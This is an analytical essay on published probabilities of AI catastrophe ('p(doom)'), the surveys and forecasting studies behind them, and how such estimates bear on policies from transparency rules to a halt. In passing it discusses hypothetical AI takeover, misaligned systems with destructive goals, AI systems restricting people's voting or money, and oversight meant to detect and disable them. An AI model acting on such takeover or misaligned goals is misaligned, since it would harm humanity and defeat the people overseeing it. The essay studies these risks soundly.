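# From Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk to Policy Recommendations

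## Estimates of AI catastrophe and the policies they are used to support

Since the early 2020s, a growing number of researchers, forecasters and company executives have publicly stated how likely they think artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. This subjective probability is usually called p(doom), and people often state it without specifying the catastrophe or a time frame. The figures range from less than one in a million to near certainty. People who state a p(doom) often go on to recommend policies, which range from rules on what AI companies must publish to a permanent end to the development of more capable systems.

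A subjective probability is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An insurer bases the probability of a car accident on counts of past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer bases the probability of a large asteroid strike on a physical model and thousands of observed smaller impacts. AI catastrophe has no such record and no trusted model, so forecasters choose a number by weighing the available arguments and partial evidence. One traditional way to give the number a meaning is through betting. A person who gives an event a 10% probability should regard as fair a bet that costs $10 and pays $100 if the event happens, though bets on extinction are impractical because nobody would be left to collect. The number must also obey the rules of probability, so it is a mistake to think extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100, whatever the evidence. But two people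 can follow every rule, read the same papers and still arrive at 1% and 50%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the blog AI as Normal Technology, concludes that governments should not rely on such figures at all.

The expression p(doom) follows the mathematical notation P(A), the probability of an event A, with the half-joking "doom" as the event. It developed in the rationalist community, an online group whose members try to reason explicitly with probabilities, and in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Members of both were used to comparing threats to humanity by giving them percentages. By September 2026 the term had reached the general news. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported for the news site Axios that questions about p(doom) were rising after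 a warning from inside the AI company Anthropic. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that stating a high figure can also be a way of showing commitment to the cause. Some of the most alarmed people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, decline to give a percentage.

### Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

"Doom" can mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the course of civilisation and people cannot take it back. It can also mean human extinction, the loss of most of the value the future could have held, or a disaster that kills a million people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three extreme outcomes. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation.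 Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may still live in material comfort. All three are forms of existential catastrophe, the standard term for human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

These events overlap but are not the same. An AI takeover could happen without killing everyone, and people could in principle use AI to design a virus that causes human extinction without any AI system taking over. A disaster that killed a million people would be among the worst events in modern history, but it would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive and able to recover. The choice of event can greatly change an estimate. In 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable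 than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. Their median estimate was 30%, but a respondent could give that answer without expecting anyone to die.

The time span matters as much. Suppose a person thinks that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and that the yearly chance stays the same afterwards. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving each decade, and a chance of 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46%, of surviving the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. The same belief therefore implies a 10% risk over a decade and a 54% risk by the end of the century. Few people think the yearly chance is constant, since many expect the danger to concentrate around the arrival of systems more capable than humans. Even so, the example shows that estimates with different end dates should not be compared without adjustment.

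Public statements about AI risk from September 2026, and the news reports of them, left much unspecified. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month with a warning that the two companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary instead said "this decade", which a reader could take to end in 2030. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in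 *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams's overall estimate could be much lower if he expects governments to act. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The headline refers to extinction, which is a different event from losing control.

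### The main estimates and how researchers obtained them

The most elaborate exercise, now dated, was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics) estimated the probability of various disasters, then spent months trying to change one another's minds, with money for those who succeeded. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimates for the same dates were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%.

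The estimates behind these medians varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more for 2100, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, compared with 88 superforecasters. In a side experiment, the organisers asked members of the public how likely extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about one in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. All these answers predate the AI systems now in use.

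Surveys collect numerical estimates without extended debate. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who have published machine-learning papers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its best-known question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023, the median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents give very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

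Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes the limits of the latest round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Some researchers reject the survey's premise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. The survey's 10% and the tournament's 3% are compatible because the survey question includes disempowerment and has no end date, while the tournament question covers only extinction by 2100.

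Self-selected groups who already worry about the subject give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event at Harvard averaged 50.5% before the event, on a version of the AI Impacts question that added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. Language models do not provide an independent check either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question, and suggests that they probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls.

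The largest recent expert panel used a different method and assessed a different event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what their peers wrote, and may then revise their answers. The panel came from 37 countries and from universities, industry, government and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated those within their own field by assigning probabilities to levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

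The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and the average for power centralisation was 18.0%. The experts then gave estimates assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons both fell to 12%, and the figure for misaligned AI fell by eight points to 9%, but no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

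Much of the difference between the Delphi panel's 21.5% by 2030 and the tournament's 3% by 2100 comes from how each defined the outcome, so the two figures do not show that expert opinion became much more pessimistic. The Delphi panel could count as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms or privacy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. The tournament asked about catastrophe separately from extinction and defined it as about 800 million deaths; its estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. That threshold is 800 times higher in lives and has no financial alternative. It may not explain the whole gap, because the panels differed and the Delphi figures are means, which a few high answers can pull up. Adding the Delphi study's 24 figures together would not give an overall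 risk, because the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of them would end in catastrophe. The study is evidence that specialists expect serious harm from AI within five years, but it does not estimate the chance of extinction.

### The range of policies

The policies that people use these estimates to support differ in cost by several orders of magnitude. Transparency rules, which require developers to publish their safety plans, test results and serious incidents, are among the cheapest. Complying with them takes staff time and means giving up some commercial secrecy. Governments and companies can choose how much to spend on safety research, which has broad support. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more of it.

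Liability makes developers pay for the harm their systems do, which leads them to buy insurance and take more care. It suits disasters after which courts still function and the company still has assets. No one would survive extinction to sue, so liability could help prevent it only by making companies careful about the smaller accidents that might come first. Licensing goes further and forbids a company to train or release certain systems until a regulator approves. This causes delays, burdens small firms, and might end open releases, in which a developer lets anyone download and run a model. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the loss of open releases as its example of a sacrifice that governments would find hard to justify to the people who must make it.

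A risk limit is the maximum probability of catastrophe that an activity may carry. The burden it places on developers depends almost entirely on the figure chosen. A developer could meet a loose limit without changing anything, while a strict one could stop development if nobody can show that a system complies. A pause stops frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, for a set time. It postpones whatever benefits those systems would have brought and may let rivals who continue catch up or move ahead. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says that getting companies and countries to slow down together could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

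The most restrictive policy is a halt, which stops development permanently or until stated conditions are met. A permanent halt would give up all the benefits of more advanced AI and require indefinite enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that air strikes should destroy the data centres of countries that break limits on computing power.

This order is rough. A slow and suspicious licensing office could cost more than a six-month pause, and a liability rule can be mild or ruinous depending on the damages. The differences between the policies also matter politically. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

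### Numbers and recommendations that do not match

People with similar estimates of catastrophic risk can favor different responses to it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, a level he described as "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He still works there. In a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff, described in SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly lowered the risk. Coxon and Hubinger were also both concerned about extinction, but one resigned while the other kept a job in alignment. Choosing an employer is not the same as supporting a law, but the choice reflects a belief about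 what reduces the danger. People who stay generally think that careful work inside a leading company does more good than withdrawing from it.

Irving draws a different conclusion from his 50% estimate. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow development, Irving thought the proposal was too weak. He thinks that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's agreement, and that any of them could stop on its own.

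In the larger AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. Respondents also chose the global pace of AI development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. These totals don't rule out that the people who wanted slower progress were mostly those who gave high probabilities. But about half of the respondents gave 10% or more and only a third wanted a slower pace, so many who see a substantial risk did not choose to slow down. General outlook followed a similar pattern in the previous round, where 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

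A smaller poll had similar results. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and nearly two-thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI, as Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports in Romanian.

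People with very different estimates can also support the same policy. One writer has published a p(doom) of 2.76% for the next 15 years, which he regards as optimistic by the standards of the AI safety community. He calls himself a defensive accelerationist, someone who wants faster innovation together with protective measures, and he supports both safety research and regulation. He reasons that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a trillion dollars, and that his own estimate could easily be too low. He wants the same thing on research as Nanda, whose estimate is 10% or more. Yudkowsky gives no percentage and recommends the strictest policy of all. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods, everyone dies. Geoffrey Hinton,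 the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He concluded in the same interview that people should be cautious, which is consistent with almost every policy on the list.

An estimate of catastrophic risk does not by itself determine which policy someone should support. Someone with a high p(doom) may reasonably oppose government control because they expect officials to make matters worse, while someone with a low one may favour it because they expect it to end a race between companies. Four people could even accept the same 10% chance of extinction this century and still disagree about a five-year pause. The first might support it because they believe it would let safety research catch up and reduce the risk to 6%. Before recommending it, though, they would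 still need to weigh the loss of five years without new medicines or higher incomes, and consider whether the same effort would improve safety more elsewhere. The second might oppose the pause, even if it had no other drawbacks, because they believe careful companies would obey it while careless ones continued, raising the risk to 12%. The third might find the pause inadequate because they believe no company may impose a 6% chance of extinction on everyone else, whatever the benefits. The fourth might distrust all of these percentages and want a policy that works tolerably well if they are wrong.

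## How much a policy changes the risk

The case for any policy rests on what would happen without it. The figure that matters for the choice is therefore a difference between two probabilities: the chance of catastrophe if governments or companies carry on as before, and the chance if they adopt the policy. Each of these is an action-conditional risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe if people follow a particular course. In the usual notation it is P(catastrophe | policy), where the vertical bar means "given". Subtracting one from the other gives the risk reduction:

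Risk reduction = P(catastrophe | no policy) − P(catastrophe | policy)

Suppose two people both put the risk at 20% without a pause. One thinks a pause would lower it to 5%, a reduction of 15 percentage points, and the other thinks it would lower it only to 18%, a reduction of 2 points. A third person puts the risk without a pause at only 8% but expects a pause to lower it to 2%. That 6-point reduction is three times as large as the one the second person expects. How large a reduction would justify a pause is a separate question about money and welfare.

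### Why a higher estimate need not favour a policy

A probability close to 100% can be hard to reduce. This complicates the assumption that the higher a risk is, the more important it is to reduce it, which Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes as common. Odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, help to explain this difficulty. A 50% risk means odds of 1 to 1, and a 95% risk means odds of 19 to 1. Suppose that a policy halves the odds of catastrophe, whatever they were before.

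| Risk without the policy | Odds without it | Odds with it | Risk with the policy | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 38 | 2.6% | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 90.5% | 4.5 points |

A policy that halves the odds of catastrophe lowers its probability p by p(1 − p)/(2 − p). The reduction is largest, at about 17 percentage points, when p is 59%. It is small for someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, because there was little risk to remove, and for someone nearly certain of catastrophe, because halving very high odds still leaves them high.

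Halving the odds is an assumption about how the policy works. A treaty that has an even chance of ending the danger, and otherwise achieves nothing, halves the probability instead. It would take 47.5 points off a 95% risk but only 2.5 off a 5% risk, so the higher estimate would make the treaty far more valuable. A safety measure that blocks one route to catastrophe can take fewer points off a high estimate than off a low one. If someone sees five independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 45% chance, their total risk estimate is 1 − 0.55⁵, or 95%. Closing one route completely lowers it to 1 − 0.55⁴, or 91%. Someone who believes only in the route that the measure closes starts from 45%, and the measure takes their estimate to zero. People with very high estimates often think that there are many separate ways to fail, which makes them doubt that any modest policy will help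 much.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument about the dangers that remain after a policy has worked. His 2023 paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same total risk of extinction, r. Humanity can then expect to last 1/r centuries, which is five if the risk is 20% per century and a thousand if it is 0.1%, so getting through the present century is worth v/r. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it by f × r. The policy is therefore worth f × r × v/r, or f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because it raises the chance of survival by more percentage points but the future it protects is likely to end sooner.

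If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism lowers its value. One percentage point of risk reduction is worth five centuries of human life when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. So preventing an AI catastrophe saves less of the future if engineered pandemics or nuclear war would probably end it soon afterwards. The effect is stronger if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 times when it is 0.2%.

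The main reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk may be high now but will fall steeply if humanity gets through a dangerous period. Thorstad accepts that this would make reducing risk highly valuable again, but only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% relative cut now is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 8.3 if it lasts five, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. He compares a short period to facing a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend, which is worth great effort to reduce, and a long one to facing the same daily chance for a year, which hardly anyone would survive whatever they did.

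His formula also shows that the ordinary intuition is right if the danger lasts one century, because the value of a proportional cut then rises with the level of risk. If the danger lasts N centuries, the value is greatest when the risk per century is about 1 in N, and it falls as the risk rises further. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what comes after AI. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe, but he explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting one body in charge that can manage the other threats. Many people who worry about AI expect something like this if AI goes well, so the paper does not settle the case that matters most to them.

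*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, replies that a very long future is not so improbable, and that even a constant risk might be well below 0.1% a year. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% per century, and 0.01% a year to about 1%. Thorstad's argument also has less force for people who care mainly about those alive today. On the simple model, a 10% relative cut in risk is still worth a tenth of a century of all human life. That is an enormous amount, though small compared with the astronomical values that Thorstad set out to challenge.

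### What the estimate already assumes

An overall p(doom) cannot replace P(catastrophe | no policy) in the subtraction, because it normally allows for what people will do about the danger. Suppose a forecaster thinks strong regulation is 60% likely, and puts the risk at 5% with it and 40% without it. The forecaster's overall p(doom) is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%, or 19%. By these estimates, regulation removes 35 percentage points of risk, but a reader who took 19% for the risk without regulation would calculate only 14. If the forecaster became 95% sure that regulation was coming, the overall figure would fall below 7%, and a politician might conclude that regulation was unnecessary, even though it would still remove 35 points of risk.

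Asteroids pose this problem in a mild form. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, a forecaster might put the chance of an impact close to zero because governments would try to deflect it. That estimate would not justify cancelling the deflection mission, since it assumes the mission will go ahead. Astronomers avoid the confusion by calculating the asteroid's path without human intervention. Climate scientists have a harder task, since people cause the emissions, but they can still describe a world in which nobody makes a special effort to cut them.

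For AI, an estimate that leaves out all human action also leaves out the danger, because no one would build the systems. Leaving out only the safety work is also unrealistic. Companies do some of that work for commercial reasons, because they want products that follow instructions, and no clear line separates it from work on preventing a catastrophe. An estimate can instead assume that someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. This condition is more definite, but developers may well use other techniques by the time they can build it. The estimate may then be far from the risk on the current path, and people who quote it often drop the condition.

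Probabilities can be useful for AI policy, though some critics conclude otherwise. A decision requires comparing two described courses of action, and neither has to assume that no one is acting to reduce the risk. One could be current laws and company practice, and the other could be the same with a licensing office added. The Delphi panel made this kind of comparison when it estimated the risks with and without extra efforts to reduce them, but those efforts were described too briefly for the difference to support any particular law.

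### Conditions on the world and on the precautions

A useful estimate includes two kinds of explicit assumptions. The first kind is about facts that are still unknown and outside anyone's control, especially how hard it is to align very capable systems with human interests. The second is about the precautions that developers and governments take. The invented figures below show how the two interact.

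| If alignment is | Current precautions | Strong precautions | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Extremely hard | 95% | 92% | 10% |

A person who assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to these three possibilities has an overall risk of 32.5% under current precautions and 22.4% under strong ones. For a more pessimistic person, who assigns 10%, 20% and 70%, the risk falls from 74.8% to 66.6%. Strong precautions therefore lower the risk by 10.1 percentage points for the first person and 8.2 for the second, although the second person's estimate is more than twice as high. Most of the benefit comes from the middle row, where the outcome depends on how much care people take. A halt would lower the pessimist's risk to 7.9%. Two people could therefore agree on every number in this table but disagree about whether to improve precautions or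 stop development, because they have different views about how hard alignment is.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the chance of an AI takeover in five situations, labelled A to E, with less and less institutional support for dealing with misaligned AI. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power for reducing the risk, and in Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort. The estimates run from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and the 68-point gap is the difference between whole situations, not the effect of a single measure. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely would reduce the overall risk by 0.68 points. The value of working towards a situation depends on how much the work changes its likelihood as well as on how safe it would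 be, which helps to explain why Greenblatt recommends that most effort go into advancing Plans C and D even though he gives Plan A the lowest risk.

### Survival stories

Another way to connect a probability of catastrophe to policies is to break it into parts and ask which part each policy changes. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, science never produces systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would lead to such systems. In the alignment story, these systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

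Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that technical barriers fail, times the chance that a ban fails given that the barriers have failed, and so on through alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues give several imaginary people different chances of success for each story, always on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

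| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Moderate disagreement about each story leads to extreme disagreement about the total risk, with the pessimist's figure 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Someone unsure whether each story has a 5% or a 25% chance of coming true ends up with a total risk between 32% and 81% (the preprint mistakenly gives the lower end as roughly 24%). Cappelen and colleagues still think the exercise supports a risk of at least 5%. Even with an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, there must be at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight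 succeeds to bring the risk down to 5%. Their estimates cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so they are not comparable with estimates for 2100.

Each story supports a different policy. If a technical plateau is likely, researchers should concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. The alignment story supports alignment research, and perhaps also treating AI systems well or giving them rights, so they have less reason to compete with people. The oversight story supports spending on tools for monitoring and shutdown. The cultural plateau leads to the most uncomfortable advice, because Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the likelier causes of a ban. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. With no disaster to alarm them, governments do nothing,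 and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. On this view, safety advocates should prepare to turn accidents into support for a ban. They might also prefer liability after the fact to licensing in advance, since licensing prevents more accidents. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a given accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and that the harm avoided also matters.

The model can also estimate how much a policy reduces risk. Suppose a monitoring programme raises the chance that oversight succeeds by ten percentage points. For the pessimist, the chance that oversight fails drops from 90% to 80%, and P(doom) falls from 65.6% to 58.3%, a reduction of 7.3 points. For the moderate optimist, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 5%, a reduction of 1.25 points. The policy is worth more under the higher risk estimate, the opposite of the example with five routes to catastrophe, because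 a single success saves humanity in the survival model, while a single failure destroys it in the five-route model. Reality probably contains both patterns. Successful oversight could save humanity, but it would have to keep working for thousands of years, and a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year would leave only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use a fault tree, a diagram that can represent both patterns because some events in it require several failures together and others require only one. The diagram also attaches measures such as research review boards to the events they might prevent. Barrett and Baum left out the numbers because many were too uncertain.

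The multiplication is correct only if every figure after the first is conditional on the earlier failures. It is easy to enter the chance that oversight would work in general by mistake. Suppose we don't know whether we live in an easy world, where each of the four protections has a 10% chance of failing, or a hard world, where each has a 90% chance. If both worlds are equally likely, each protection has a 50% chance of failing on its own, and multiplying the four gives 6.25%. But the chance that all four fail is 0.01% in the easy world and 65.61% in the hard world, so the correct answer is the average, about 33%. Once a ban and alignment have both failed, we are probably in the hard world, so oversight will probably fail too. Cappelen and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that strategic conflict between AI systems and humanity would undermine both alignment and oversight.

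Policies can also change several of the four chances at once. The alignment fan's 21.6% would fall to 18% if better monitoring raised the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50%. But if that monitoring also prevented accidents that would have provoked a ban, and so cut the chance of a ban from 20% to 4%, P(doom) would return to 21.6%. A drop that large may be unlikely, but the example shows why it isn't safe to change one number and assume the others stay the same. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions than the overall probability.

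### Asking forecasters about conditions

Researchers can also ask people directly how an event would change their risk estimates, without building a model. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this between 2022 and 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Small groups then estimated the probability of a selection of these events, and the risk of extinction if each one happened. The average starting estimate of extinction risk was 16.8% among the experts and 0.25% among the superforecasters.

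Of the possible events by 2030, both groups rated AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money as the most informative. On average, this event would multiply the experts' estimates by 1.9 and the superforecasters' by 13.4, though most of the second figure comes from one superforecaster who would go from 0.1% to 10%. If no AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) had passed certain tests of alignment by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half but the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters took this as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings mainly as a demonstration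 of the method.

These questions were mostly about warning signs, and the answers should not be read as the effects of policies. The study ranked questions by their value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to shift their estimate. A question about an unlikely event therefore scores low even if the event would change the risk greatly. Among superforecasters, a question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13% of the maximum. They may have thought restrictions would do little, or that restrictions were very unlikely.

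There is a deeper difficulty, which would remain if every question named a policy. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links between events to be causal, and governments are more likely to act when the situation already looks dangerous. Suppose that a policy cuts the risk by two-fifths in every situation, as in this invented example:

| Situation | Chance it arises | Chance that governments adopt the policy | Risk without it | Risk with it |
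|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence appears | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| No alarming evidence | 80% | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Averaged over both situations, the policy would cut the risk from 14% to 8.4%. But a forecaster who hears only that governments have adopted it will infer that alarming evidence has probably appeared, and should put the risk at 21%. If governments have not adopted it, the right forecast is about 7%. Both forecasts are accurate, but comparing them would wrongly suggest that the policy triples the risk.

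Forecasters can avoid treating a policy's adoption as evidence of danger by estimating, for example, the risk if a lottery imposed the policy next month and the risk if the lottery left things as they are. They would then have to imagine a law without the public alarm that would normally produce it, and companies might obey such a law less willingly. The Forecasting Research Institute lists conditional forecasts about policies among its methods, and McCaslin and colleagues describe a later stage of the work on which policies would reduce the risk most, and at what cost.

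Forecasters' estimates of how much a policy would reduce the risk depend on how high they think the risk is to begin with. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes another of the institute's projects, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If both groups expected a policy to halve the risk, the worried group would expect a reduction of 10 percentage points and the sceptics a reduction of 0.06. Estimates of the initial risk can also change during a study. In the *Conditional Trees* study, the superforecasters' average rose from 0.25% to 0.94% between two surveys, largely because one person's estimate rose from 1% to 4.2%.

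Scoring the forecasts is even harder. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts a public version of the questions, *Conditional Trees* (2024), which runs until 2100 and pairs extinction with each of four warning signs. A forecast that depends on a condition can be tested only if the condition comes true, so no one can observe what would have happened under a policy that governments rejected. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, when the first questions are settled in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. This would test whether the forecasters are consistent, but it would not measure the effect of any policy.

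## Weighing the risk against costs and benefits

A policy that lowers the risk of catastrophe may still cost more than it is worth. Economists usually approach such questions by comparing expected losses, meaning each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Let L stand for the loss from a catastrophe, and C for everything people give up by adopting the policy. Without the policy, their expected loss is P(catastrophe | no policy) × L. With it, their expected loss is P(catastrophe | policy) × L, and they bear the cost C as well. The policy leaves them better off when the second total is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

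Risk reduction × L > C

For a pause or a halt, C is mostly the benefits of AI that people lose or receive later. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely should count these benefits at less than their full value. If the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 50%, then half the time nobody would have lived to enjoy them.

### Putting a price on a risk of death

Governments compare lives with money by using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use figures of about that size, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At the same rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1%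 of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual US economic output per person, which is about $85,000.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would lower the risk of human extinction from 5% to 4% and cost each American $40,000 in lost income. If each life is valued at $10 million, the reduction is worth $100,000 per person, so the benefits exceed the costs. A lower starting estimate can reverse the result. If the pause removes a fifth of the risk, its benefits equal its costs when the starting risk is $40,000 ÷ (1/5 × $10 million), or 2%, which is the break-even probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore reject the pause.

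Suppose that AI would also have sped up medical research, so the pause lets 0.8% of the population die who would otherwise have lived. At the same value per life, those deaths cost $80,000 per member of the population. This raises the total cost to $120,000 and the break-even probability to 6%, so the person who puts the risk at 5% should now reject the pause too. Much of the disagreement described below is about how large this medical cost would be.

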